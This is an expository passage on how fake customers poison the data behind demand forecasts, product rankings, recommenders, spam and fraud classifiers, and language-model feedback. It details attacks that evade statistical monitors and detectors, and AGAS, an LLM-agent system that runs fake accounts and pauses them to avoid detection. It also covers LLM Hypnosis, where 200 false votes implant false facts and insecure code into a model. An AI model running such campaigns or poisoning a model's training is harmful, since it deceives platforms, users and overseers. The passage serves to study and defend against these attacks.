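The business in this study forecasts demand with a Bayesian model. The model starts with probabilities for different levels of demand, updates them after each observation and produces a probability for every possible future value. The business then chooses the action with the highest expected benefit. Naveiro's attacker wants to change that decision and needs to move the forecast only far enough to do so, whereas earlier attacks on forecasts tried to move the predictions towards a target.

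The monitor compares the current model with an alternative model. For each new observation it calculates a Bayes factor, which is the probability that the current model gave to the observation divided by the probability that the alternative gave to it. A factor below 1 means that the alternative predicted better. To catch slow changes as well as single strange days, the monitor combines the factors over time:

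V today = H today × the smaller of 1 and V yesterday

H is the day's Bayes factor, and the monitor raises an alarm when V falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a single day with a factor of 0.05 sets off the alarm. A run of days with a factor of 0.7 sets it off on the seventh day, because 0.7 to the seventh power is about 0.08. Days on which the current model predicts better raise V again.

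The attacker looks for false data that change the decision while keeping the lowest value of V as high as possible. Naveiro approximates the best solution with simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and keeps those that improve the result. Early on, it also accepts some that make the result worse, so it doesn't get stuck.

In the advertising experiment, a company has observed traffic to a web page for 500 periods and must decide whether to buy an advertisement that will appear in period 550. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is worth buying only if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. Without the attack, the forecast is about 80 visitors, and the company would lose 24 by buying the advertisement. The attacker adds a small number of fake connections from period 480 to period 500, which raises the forecast for period 550 above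 105, and the company buys the advertisement. V stays close to its level without the attack, so the monitor gives no alarm.

A few connections can have such a large effect because the model includes a trend. If fakes made traffic appear to grow by an extra half a visitor per period, a straight-line forecast for 50 periods ahead would rise by 25 visitors. Simple exponential smoothing has no trend, so ten fakes a day could never add more than ten to the grocer's forecast.

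In the stock experiment, a supermarket has 70 days of sales data with a weekly pattern and must choose how much of a product to stock for the following weekend, Friday to Sunday. The best order is 136 units. The attacker can falsify the sales figures for the three weeks before the decision, and the method finds a set of false figures that reduces the order to 116 without triggering an alarm. Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this cut is 20 units, or 15%. Meeting that goal would have required an order of 108 units or fewer.

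The successful attack lowers sales gradually over the three weekends, so the model adapts to what looks like declining weekend demand. Naveiro also searched for the false data that differed least overall from the real data. That attack also reduced the order to 116, but it set off the monitor. Small changes were not enough to avoid detection, because they also had to fit the model's forecast, which had adapted by then.

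These conditions are demanding because the attacker must know the company's model, its costs and all the honest data. Naveiro suggests that the attacker could be an insider. The attacker also plans everything in advance and doesn't have to react to surprises. Each experiment uses one data series, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

Fake customers could in principle carry out the advertising attack, because it only adds visits. The stock attack requires access to the sales records, since fake customers can't delete real sales. They might get a similar result by holding slightly more stock in carts each weekend, but Naveiro didn't test this, and it would leave a record of abandoned carts.

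### Why gradual changes escape monitors

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, reach a similar conclusion in a different setting, where an attacker secretly alters the actions of an automated controller. They argue that limiting the size of each change doesn't make an attack hard to detect. What matters is how much information each observation gives about whether something has changed. They use a result from the statistics of change detection, which in simplified form is:

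shortest average delay before detection ≈ ln(T) / I

T is the average time between false alarms that the business will accept, and I is the average information per observation. The formula becomes exact only when false alarms are very rare, but it gives the grocer a useful estimate. For a bell curve, I is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, so ten fakes a day give 100/800, or 0.125. If the grocer accepts one false alarm a year, ln(365) is 5.9, and dividing that by 0.125 shows that even the best monitor needs about 47 days to detect the fakes. With five fakes a day, it needs about 190 days. A burst of 100 fakes gives 12.5 units of information in one day, which is more than the 5.9 needed, so the monitor can detect it the same day.

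The estimate of 47 days assumes that the monitor keeps comparing orders with the old average of 100. Many monitors instead compare each day's orders with the latest forecast, which adapts to the fakes, so the errors shrink as the forecast moves further from real demand. Orders exceed the forecast by an average of ten on the first day, eight on the second and little more than one on the tenth. If the monitor treats each day's error as separate evidence, the information from all these days adds up to only about 0.35, however long the attack lasts. That is far below the 5.9 in the formula, so such a monitor may never detect the fakes.

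A fixed comparison will also raise an alarm when real demand grows, for example if the bread becomes popular and real orders rise from 100 to 110. *AI Product Security* (2023), a guide for developers, warns that checks on the distribution of data may not separate natural drift from poisoning. It suggests looking at where unusual data come from, because repeated outliers from a small group of participants could indicate an attack. This helps less when coordinated fake customers each place only one order.

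### Poisoned forecasts beyond the shop

Much of the experimental work on poisoned forecasts concerns electricity, where companies use demand forecasts to decide how much power to generate. Petropoulos and colleagues name retail among the fields vulnerable to false data, but the experiments they describe come from electricity, gas and traffic. In one of these studies, common electricity forecasting models failed to forecast reliably after large attacks on their data.

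*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes experiments in which researchers altered records of past electricity demand, past temperatures or both. All three attacks worked, even with detectors in place. The temperature attack matters for shops because it corrupted a different input to the forecast and left the demand figures untouched. A shop that uses page views or cart additions to forecast sales has the same weakness. An attacker could raise the forecast with fake page views, which cost almost nothing, and a manager who checked the sales records would find no errors.

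These experiments usually give the attacker more power than a fake customer has. *Data Poisoning* also describes a case of model poisoning, in which some participants training a shared model send false updates. *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), which studies forecasts of mobile-network traffic, notes that a standard method for finding the most damaging false data requires access to the model's internal design.

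In *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017) designed an ordering rule for a shop that sees only its sales and knows nothing about how demand arises. Over time, the rule's regret, which is its extra cost compared with the best fixed order in hindsight, is close to the lowest that any rule can guarantee, whatever the sequence of demand. However, they assume that the market doesn't react to the shop's orders, because it seems far-fetched that a whole market would act against one firm. A coordinated group of fake customers could break this assumption by watching the stock level and choosing its next step accordingly. Low regret is also a poor measure of success if fake orders count as demand, because the best fixed order would then include stock for customers who don't exist.

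*Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) allows an adversary to corrupt the data in a problem of allocating resources over time. It proves that no online policy can improve on how its algorithm's regret depends on the number of corrupted periods, even if the policy knows that number in advance. The model is more general than the newsvendor problem, so the result doesn't give a number for the grocer.

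In an online shop, false demand can also create some real demand. Recommendations affect sales, and Petropoulos and colleagues point out that a shop's stock influences which products it recommends. A grocer with too much bread might show it to more visitors, and some of them would buy it. The excess in the forecast would then fade more slowly than in the table above, because real orders would have replaced some of the fake ones.

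## How fake clicks and purchases move rankings and recommendations

A bad ranking limits what a shop can learn next, because few customers look far down a list and the shop gets no data on products that nobody sees. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 BuzzFeed report that some Amazon sellers were paying "black hat" companies $10,000 a month to reach a top position. The paper presents a mathematical model of a shop that has to learn the best order for its products while some of its visitors are fake.

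### How a few early fakes can lock in the wrong order

In the model, a shop shows the same products to each of T visitors in turn and can change the order for each visitor. A real customer starts at the top of the list and clicks on each product they reach with a fixed probability specific to that product. The customer leaves after a click, so each customer clicks at most once. A customer who doesn't click either gives up or moves on to the next product.

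F of the T visitors are fake. They can click on anything or nothing, and one party can direct them all and choose each step based on everything that has happened so far. The shop sees only which product a visitor clicked on, or where they stopped looking, so it can't tell fake visitors from real customers. The best order ranks products from highest to lowest click probability. Regret here counts only real clicks, because fake ones earn the shop nothing.

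A standard way to learn such an order is an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each product a score:

score = share of viewers who clicked + allowance for uncertainty

In a common version, the allowance is √(2 ln t / m), where t is the number of visitors so far and m is the number who have seen the product. The product with the highest score goes on top. A product with little data has a large allowance, so it can reach the top, but it drops if customers don't click. Without fakes, the regret of such an algorithm grows only with the logarithm of T.

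Golrezaei and colleagues show how this can fail with two products. Every real customer who sees product A clicks on it, and half of those who see product B click on it. Real customers look only at the top position, so the shop should always put A there.

Suppose a million people will visit the shop. In the attack used in the proof, about 380 fake customers arrive first and click on nothing. The algorithm alternates between the products, so each gets about 190 views and no clicks. Another 380 fakes then click on B whenever it is on top, and never on A. B's score jumps, and it stays on top.

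After that, all the visitors are real. Half of them click on B, so its score stays at about 0.5 or higher. A still has no clicks from 190 views, so its score is just its allowance, which even after a million visitors is only √(2 × 13.8 / 190), or 0.38. Over those million visits, the algorithm never puts A back on top, so no real customer sees it, and the shop loses almost half a million clicks because of about 760 fake visitors. A's allowance keeps growing, but so slowly that the shop would need about 20 billion visitors before A returned to the top.

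Most of the damage comes from making A look bad. If the fakes had only clicked on B, real customers would have seen B and clicked half the time, so B's estimate would have fallen back and A would have returned to the top. The algorithm can correct an estimate that is too high because it keeps showing the product, but it can't correct one so low that it stops showing the product.

Theorem 1 shows that, for some ranking problem with two products, a number of fakes of order log²(T) causes UCB to have regret of order T, where T is the number of visitors. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of visitors, while the number of fakes required grows much more slowly. With the constants in the proof, about 1,360 fakes would be enough for a shop with 100 million visitors, less than twice as many as for a shop with one million.

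The theorem describes a worst case. Real customers often look past the first product, and the fakes have to arrive before the shop has much data. If 100,000 real customers had already seen A and clicked on it, 760 fakes who ignored it would lower its click rate only from 100% to about 99%. But shops list new products all the time, and each starts without any data.

Golrezaei and colleagues also simulated a less extreme shop with ten products, whose click probabilities ranged from 2% to 30%. Customers looked at the top four. About 20,000 of the two million visitors were fakes trying to promote the sixth- and seventh-best products. A UCB algorithm for ranked lists soon settled on an order with both of these products in the top four, and it kept losing clicks until the end of the simulation. FAR and FORC, two algorithms which the researchers designed to tolerate fakes, eventually found the best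 order.

Fake customers made up only 1% of all visitors in the simulation, but they came early, and until they ran out, three out of four visitors were fake. A shop that compared this traffic with its usual numbers would probably notice, unless it expected a rush because the products were new.

### Products that customers view together

Many shops also show a list on each product page, under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". These lists can rely on co-visits, which are cases where the same person visits two pages, usually in one session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, describe the usual calculation. In the version that Amazon has published, it is:

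similarity = visits to both pages / √(visits to the first × visits to the second)

The shop then lists the products with the highest similarity to the one on the page. Dividing by total visits keeps bestsellers from filling every list, but it favours products with few visits.

Suppose the page for a rain jacket has had 10,000 visits. The last product in its list of related items is a pair of boots with 2,500 visits, and 200 people have visited both pages. The similarity is 200/√(10,000 × 2,500), or 0.04. A new hat has had 100 visits, none from people who also visited the jacket's page. If 49 fake customers open both pages, the hat ranks above the boots, even though about four times as many real people visited both the boots and the jacket. YouTube's published method divides by the product of the two totals without taking the square root, so nine fake customers would be enough. It also excludes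 videos with very few views, which blocks the easiest cases.

An attacker can't delete real co-visits, but can push a rival's product off a list by promoting the products just below it. This takes more fake visits, because several products have to move up.

Yang, Gong and Cai tested their attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, trying to promote 20 items and demote another 20 on each. They spent about a week estimating how each service worked, then used a single computer to open pairs of pages for three weeks. It made about 2,400 of these false co-visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay, or about 100,000 in total. On Amazon and Yelp, it made 3,000 every 12 hours. The connections that disguised the computer's location cost about $10 a month.

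The attack worked on all five services, though not equally well. On YouTube, a promoted video reached the lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and those videos had more than 600,000 views in total. More than half of the attempts to get a video onto a particular list or push one off it succeeded. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others. On LinkedIn, a promoted person appeared on about 15 more lists than before.

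On eBay, the researchers could attack fewer lists, and a smaller share of their attempts succeeded. They attribute this to eBay not showing an item's view count, which meant they had to guess how many false visits each attempt needed. eBay also seemed to give much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, and the researchers had to create ten accounts. Some positions on Yelp's lists never changed, perhaps because businesses had paid for them.

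Amazon posed a different obstacle because it showed the "also viewed" list only for products with fewer than about five recent sales, and then replaced it with a list based on purchases. The researchers excluded successfully attacked products from their results if this happened. The Amazon figures therefore cover only products where a change could last, which were mostly slow sellers.

The researchers didn't test lists based on purchases because buying the items would have cost too much. To create a false link between two products, a fake customer has to buy both, and the popular one probably belongs to another seller, so the attacker has to pay its full price or return it. But purchases are much rarer than views, so a few fake ones may be enough to create the link for a product that rarely sells.

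These experiments changed what real users saw. Yang, Gong and Cai argue that the risk was very low because the attacks were small and affected few links between items. They reported the attacks to the companies and confirmed that their work was exempt from ethics board review. To test personal recommendations on YouTube, they used 25 of their own accounts as victims.

They also proposed countermeasures. A service could hide exact view counts. In their simulation of 100,000 items, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%. A service could also limit how much one account can add to the link between two items, or give registered users more weight, as eBay apparently did. It could look for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits, or ask very active visitors to solve a puzzle, though none of the five services used such puzzles at the time.

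These results are nearly ten years old and describe the services as they were then. Even in 2017, the researchers noted that Google had published a new deep-learning recommender for YouTube and that they didn't know whether their attack would work on it.

### Fake profiles, from simple shilling to optimised attacks

A learned recommender goes beyond pairs of products by using collaborative filtering, which predicts what one customer will like from the records of others with similar tastes. An attacker can exploit this with fake profiles. Each profile is a fake customer's record, containing the product the attacker wants to promote (the target) and other products (fillers). The fillers make the fake customer resemble real ones, so the recommender predicts that those real customers will like the target too. Researchers call this a shilling attack, after the shills who pretend to be satisfied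 customers.

The early attacks chose fillers by simple rules. In a random attack, each fake customer rates randomly chosen products. In a bandwagon attack, the fillers are bestsellers, which gives each fake customer something in common with many real ones. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021), such attacks often have little effect because they ignore how the recommender works.

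Later attacks treat the choice of fillers as an optimisation problem. The attacker trains a substitute for the shop's recommender and uses it to work out which profiles would put the target on the most lists. Success is usually measured by the hit ratio, the share of real users who find the target among their top recommendations. Huang and colleagues developed such an attack for neural-network recommenders and tested it on two sets of film ratings and one of music listening. The number of fake users was 5% of the number of real ones.

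In the music data, the attack made unpopular items reach about 52.6 times more users, but those items had reached almost no one before. With randomly chosen films in the larger film dataset, MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio after the attack was 0.0099, so about 1% of real users were shown the target film. The dataset has about 6,000 users, so about 300 fake accounts put a film on the lists of about 60 people, some of whom might have been shown it anyway.

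The attack also worked with incomplete information. With only 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio fell slightly to 0.0092. When the researchers didn't know the recommender's design, the attack still reached about 5.5 times more users in a smaller film dataset.

Huang and colleagues also trained a detector to separate fake users from real ones by their rating patterns. It worked well against earlier attacks but mistook about 30% of their own fake users for real ones. Attacks that remove the pattern a detector relies on will often evade it, and recent studies have found much larger gaps in detection.

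An attacker who guesses wrong about which recommender a system uses can lose much of the benefit. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested an earlier attack, RevAdv, on MovieLens-1M. RevAdv builds its fake profiles for one recommender. These profiles increased the hit ratio of the target films by 32% on that recommender, but by only 16%, 18% and 22% on three others.

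The attacker in this test also had all the real users' data, which few sellers would have. Film ratings and product reviews are often public, but clicks and purchases usually aren't. Xie and colleagues then developed a method that makes fake profiles less dependent on one recommender by optimising them against a deliberately unfavourable version of the substitute. This reduces the loss from guessing the wrong recommender, but the method still assumes access to the real data.

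### Groups of agents that adapt

In all of these attacks, the attacker writes the fake profiles in advance. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, a system in which a language model runs the campaign instead. One agent coordinates a group of fake users, each run by another agent. Some fake users promote the target, others behave like ordinary customers and the rest do nothing for a while.

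After each round, the coordinator checks the recommendations that its own accounts receive. It does not need access to other users' lists or the recommender's internals. If the target is moving up, the group continues. If the target stops moving or the platform seems to be ignoring the group's actions, the coordinator slows the campaign and pauses suspicious accounts. AGAS is therefore a dynamic attacker, and a filter that quietly discards false events may give it useful feedback.

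Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS on six public datasets with several kinds of recommender. The table shows their results for one common kind, matrix factorisation, which describes every user and item by a short list of numbers. PoisonRec is an earlier attack that learns by trial and error, and AgentAttack uses a language model to choose among ready-made profiles. The attacks target unpopular items. The detection figures come from tests of five detectors on five of the datasets.

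| Attack | Users shown the target, MovieLens-100K | Users shown the target, Amazon reviews | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 0.04% | – |
| Random | 0.41% | 0.12% | Not reported |
| Bandwagon | 0.62% | 0.20% | Not reported |
| PoisonRec | 1.34% | 0.58% | 59–92% |
| AgentAttack | 1.36% | 0.57% | 57–89% |
| AGAS | 4.00% | 1.61% | 26–35% |

AGAS reached about three times as many users as the best earlier attacks, and the accuracy of recommendations for real users stayed close to normal. It needed about 24 minutes of preparation to get a target into the top ten, while some earlier attacks needed hours of training. With a small language model, AGAS reached only about half as many users as it did with the strongest one.

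The absolute numbers are still small, since MovieLens-100K has 943 users and 4% of them is about 38 people. The effect grew steadily as fakes increased from 0.5% to 3% of users, though more slowly in the Amazon data.

The detectors were only 33% to 40% accurate against AGAS, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each account. These results show that AGAS misleads detectors designed for older attacks, but they don't show what share of its fakes a detector would catch among a shop's real customers. If fakes were no more than 3% of users, a detector that called every account genuine would be at least 97% accurate, so the detectors must have been tested on a group with a much larger share of fakes.

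### Generative recommenders and trigger products

Most recommenders score every product for each customer and show the products with the highest scores. A generative recommender instead turns each product into a short code and predicts the next code in a customer's history piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Some large short-video platforms already use such systems. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied how fake histories affect these systems.

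Their attacker wants the recommender to suggest the target right after a customer looks at a particular popular product, known as the trigger. In one of their examples, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal hose clamp. The attack moved the clamp from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place for a customer whose last item was the caliper.

The researchers first compared two attacks in which fake histories made up 1% of all histories. When each fake history consisted of random products followed by the target, the attack had almost no effect. In a dataset of industrial products sold on Amazon, the share of test histories for which the target appeared in the top ten rose by 0.1 percentage points. When they put the trigger just before the target, the share rose by 43.3 points. With the trigger, the increase was 33.5 points instead of zero in a dataset of office products,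 and 9.8 points instead of 1.3 in a dataset of short videos.

The recommender learns which products tend to follow which, so the same number of fake interactions has a much larger effect when they all link the same two products. Fake interactions that only make a product appear more often spread their influence over every product that comes before it. The co-visit attack works for a similar reason.

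The full AlignPoison attack also chooses the earlier products in each fake history. By querying the recommender for suggestions, it finds popular products after which the trigger already tends to be suggested. When 0.5% of the histories were fake, the increase was 36.7 points for industrial products, 21.5 for office products and 23.2 for videos. The best of the simpler methods reached 22.7, 15.0 and 11.3. Recommendations after other products stayed about as accurate as before, with a small drop for videos.

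Adding more fakes didn't always strengthen the attack. Doubling them to 1% raised the increase for industrial products to 52.4 points but left it at about 23 points for videos. Some simpler attacks became weaker. In one that used bestsellers as fillers, doubling the fakes cut the increase for office products from 11.5 points to 5.0.

Zhang and colleagues tested only histories that ended with the trigger, so these effects are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones reported for AGAS. If the caliper is the latest product for 1% of a shop's customers, an increase of 36.7 points among them adds about 0.4 points to the share of all customers who see the clamp. That may be enough for a seller, because people who have just looked at a measuring tool are more likely than the average customer to buy workshop supplies.

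Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the fakes with Fraudulent Action Propagation, an established detector of shilling attacks from 2015. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would catch. A second method, based on the recommender's internal representation of each history, had more trouble with these fakes than with those of a bandwagon attack.

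This is strong evidence against relying on that detector, but other methods might still detect the attack. Every fake history ends with the same kind of step, from a bestseller to a product that hardly anyone buys. A shop could look for obscure products that suddenly follow one bestseller much more often. The researchers didn't study defences systematically.

### What fixed datasets leave out

Apart from the tests on live services in 2017, the evidence on recommenders comes mainly from public datasets. Researchers add fake profiles to old records, train the recommender again and count how many recommendation lists contain the target item. This makes attacks easy to compare but leaves out much of what would happen in a shop.

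The records don't show how customers would react to a promotion. In a live shop, real customers would see the promoted product, and many would ignore it. The next version of the model would learn from this, just as UCB corrects its estimate of an overrated product. If customers liked the product, their clicks would keep it on the lists after the fake customers had gone. A study that trains the model once misses both effects, so it can't show how long a promotion lasts. The live tests did involve real customers, but Yang, Gong and Cai measured places on lists, and nobody knows how many people clicked or bought anything.

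The datasets also don't show what an attack would cost. Adding a fake user to a file is free, and one percent of users is only nine accounts in MovieLens-100K but thousands on a large platform. Small datasets may therefore make large attacks look easier than they are. However, a seller who only wants one product to appear next to one bestseller may need far fewer accounts, as the example of the hat and the jacket suggests.

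Defenders also look weaker in these studies because the data leaves out information that could help them. Film rating datasets contain no network addresses, payment details or browsing records, so the detectors had to rely almost entirely on what each account rated or bought, which is the part of a fake customer's behaviour that an attacker can control most easily.

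## How false votes, reports and payments corrupt what a model is taught

Forecasting and ranking models learn mostly from how often customers do something, so each false order or click adds a little to a total. Classifiers learn from labels, which are the answers that training treats as correct, such as "spam" for an email or "fraud" for an order. When labels come from customers' votes, reports and payments, a fake customer can give the model a wrong answer to learn from.

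### Why a few false labels carry great weight

Suppose a spammer sends an email to 100,000 real people and to 1,000 accounts that the spammer controls. About 1% of the real people, or 1,000, report it as spam, and the rest delete or ignore it. The controlled accounts all vote "not spam". Because so few real recipients vote, these accounts cast half of the votes despite being only about 1% of the recipients. By comparison, 1,000 false orders added to a shop's 100,000 real ones would make its demand figure only 1% too high.

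False labels also damage the tests that could reveal them. A company usually tests a classifier on labelled examples that it held back from training. If those labels come from the same users, some of them will be false too, and the test will mark a model correct when it repeats the spammer's answers.

Honest users also make mistakes. In experiments, people sorting emails into spam and legitimate messages got 3% to 7% wrong. One wrong vote is therefore weak evidence that an account is fake.

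### Spammers who vote "not spam"

Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a stock forecast, but Google has described attacks on its spam filter's training data. Elie Bursztein, who led the company's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. At least four large campaigns took place between late November 2017 and early 2018.

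Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the spammers want to shift the classifier's boundary between good and bad email. The term is narrower than OWASP's "skewing", which covers any metric. His account is good evidence that spammers tried to poison the filter, but not that they succeeded. He describes the campaigns as attempts and doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether more spam reached people's inboxes.

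Spammers were already using this method years earlier. *Spam or ham* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers had taken over real people's accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then treated the messages as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have been using this way. A hijacked account is harder to detect than a newly created one because it has a real person's history.

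### False complaints against rivals

A false "not spam" vote makes spam look legitimate. Attackers also use false feedback to try to discredit legitimate products, for example by reporting a competitor's product as counterfeit. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and treats it separately. He mentions a black-market post that discussed how to use Google against a competitor, and a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

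Fake customers can't delete a rival's real orders, but they can add complaints that count against the rival.

False complaints poison a model only when the platform trains it on them. A classifier trained on false complaints may also reject similar products from sellers nobody has complained about. If the platform instead automatically hides any product with 50 complaints, the attacker has abused a fixed rule, and no model has learned anything. In the CNN case, the ratings were an attack on the app's ranking, and it isn't known whether any model was trained on them.

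It can also be hard to tell who is behind an attack. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content, either to hide what they were doing or to get innocent users punished. A shop that finds hundreds of false votes for a product therefore can't assume the seller arranged them.

### Late payments and undetected fraud

A shop's fraud detector also needs labels, but customers don't normally vote on whether an order is fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a process in which professional investigators provide the labels. They look into orders that the detection system flags and cases that colleagues pass on, for instance after complaints to customer service.

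A shop can also label orders by whether they were paid. *Data poisoning in action*, from the security company F-Secure and based on Samuel Marchal's research there, describes a hypothetical shop that labels paid orders legitimate and unpaid orders fraudulent. A fraudster places an order and doesn't pay on time, so the shop labels it fraudulent. When the fraudster pays late, the shop changes the label to legitimate. The next time the shop retrains its fraud detection model, the model learns that similar orders are legitimate.

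This is called label flipping, because the attacker changes the label of an example already in the data. A fraudster might also get a label changed by telling customer support that the shop had made a mistake. A simpler attack adds new examples, like the small paid orders described earlier. In F-Secure's version, these orders have the same name, address and other details as the ones the fraudster plans to leave unpaid later.

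Either attack may cost less than it seems, since the fraudster receives the goods. Someone who pays for 20 jackets at $40 each spends $800 but can use or resell them. If the detector then lets through an order for a $2,000 computer that the fraudster never pays for, the attack was probably profitable.

F-Secure's late-payment scenario is hypothetical, and its experiment used synthetic data instead of real orders. Marchal generated 200 points, each described by two numbers and assigned to one of two classes, and trained two classifiers on them. Logistic regression separated the classes with a straight line, while a support vector machine could draw a curved boundary. The attack calculated the most damaging points to add, so an attacker would need at least approximate knowledge of the model and its training data.

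The attack needed 21 false points to make logistic regression misjudge one chosen point, but only 12 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine's curved boundary can bend around a small group of false points, whereas logistic regression's straight boundary can't include them without misjudging many genuine ones.

The result was reversed when the goal was to lower the model's overall accuracy. According to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, a shorter account of the same work, this took 100 false points for each model. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 95% to 81.5%. Logistic regression fell from 91.5% to 53% in F-Secure's account and 56% in the shorter one, barely better than guessing. A fraudster usually wants the model to make a single exception, which flexible models learn more easily.

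*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack on banks in which a fraudulent transfer that evades the detector enters the training data as legitimate, so the fraudster doesn't need to change any labels. The next model is more likely to accept a similar transfer, perhaps for a larger amount.

In one study, the attacker controls the accounts of 30 victims and builds a substitute for the bank's fraud detector. The attacker then creates transfers that resemble each victim's usual spending and submits only those that the substitute accepts. The researchers tested the attack on two sets of real bank transactions, to which they added artificial frauds.

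An attacker who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the detectors caught the attacks 55% to 91% of the time. But the attacks lasted long enough, in some cases a couple of months, for the attacker to steal between €41,995 and €388,342 on average.

A real bank could correct some of these labels when victims noticed the missing money and complained. A shop also needs complaints to correct its labels, so it can't protect them by ignoring complaints, even though fraudsters can make false ones.

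### What Tay learned from its users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous example of users corrupting a model, but the evidence that it learned from them is weak. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and shut it down after 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Tay was meant to learn more about language as more people talked to it. In a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), the company wrote, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

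However, Tay also repeated whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". A press report in the AI Incident Database found that many, but not all, of its worst messages were such repetitions. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first described the incident as poisoning, then withdrew the claim after its author found no evidence that Tay later reused the text it had repeated. The blogger Smerity found that many of Tay's most widely shared replies were nearly identical to older posts, which suggests that its original training data contained offensive material. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability", but a group of users can exploit a repeat function without changing the model.

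### Implanting false facts with 200 votes

Language-model assistants that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more clearly exposed. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) describes how an attacker can do more than vote on what the model would have said anyway, even though users can't write the assistant's answers.

In one attack, a user asks the model to flip a coin and answer that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if it lands on heads, or that no such species is known if it lands on tails. The user gives a thumbs up to the false answer and a thumbs down to the true one. When the company trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, even to users who never mention a coin.

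The coin flip matters because the model has to give the false answer sometimes but not always. The attacker can't reward an answer the model never gives, and votes would hardly change a model that always gives it, since training couldn't make that answer any more likely. The coin-flip request produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with another small model, Zephyr-7B.

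The researchers built training sets of 2,000 examples instead of collecting votes on a live service. In each set, 200 examples were false votes from the attacker, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset of ratings that stood in for honest users. If each request and vote took a minute, one person could cast 200 votes in three hours and 20 minutes.

They trained Zephyr-7B mainly with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, while keeping the model close to its earlier version. They then tested the model without the coin-flip instruction, both by offering it a true and a false answer and by asking it open questions. The table shows the results with 200 false votes.

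| What the votes promoted | False or insecure option chosen from two | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | 65%, up from 5% | Model returned to its original answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model returned to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The 65% figure comes from a version of the attack that adds the question "What is a Wag?" after the coin-flip instruction. Without the question, the figure was 51%. The attack barely changed the model's results on a standard test of general ability, so a company that checked only general ability before release would probably have missed it.

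The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared when the model had to write its own answer. The model learned from the votes to add a setting that stops a program from checking a website's security certificate. An attacker on the same network could then intercept the data the program sends. A programmer might not notice because the code still works.

False facts were much harder to implant. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them false, the model still gave its original answers to open questions. In an early test with 10,000 examples, half of them false, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

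Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it contradict facts it has learned. The coin-flip instruction may also be an obstacle, because it may teach the model to give the false answer mostly when someone asks it to flip a coin. By contrast, when the researchers put questions and false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users can't do, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions.

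Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 false votes among 10,000 genuine examples, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The number of false votes mattered more than their share. The researchers think this is because the false votes all push the model in one direction, while the honest votes concern other subjects and don't push it back.

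If that is right, a large number of users protects a model only if some of them vote on the subject the attacker targets. Real users would rarely ask about a wag, but thousands of programmers might ask for code that connects to a website, and some would give a thumbs down to an insecure answer. The experiments didn't include such opposing votes. They also stopped at 10,000 genuine examples, far fewer than a popular assistant could collect.

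The choice of training method seems to matter more than the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the test with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and they call the effects comparable. But they report that the model made false choices 11% of the time in the multiple-choice test with DPO, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO. On open questions, the DPO figure was 5%.

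The paper shows that one ordinary user's votes could change a small model for everyone who uses it, and that insecure habits are easier to spread this way than false facts. It doesn't show that the attack works on a commercial assistant. The researchers used GPT-5 only to test the coin-flip request and never trained it, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### A new model every five hours

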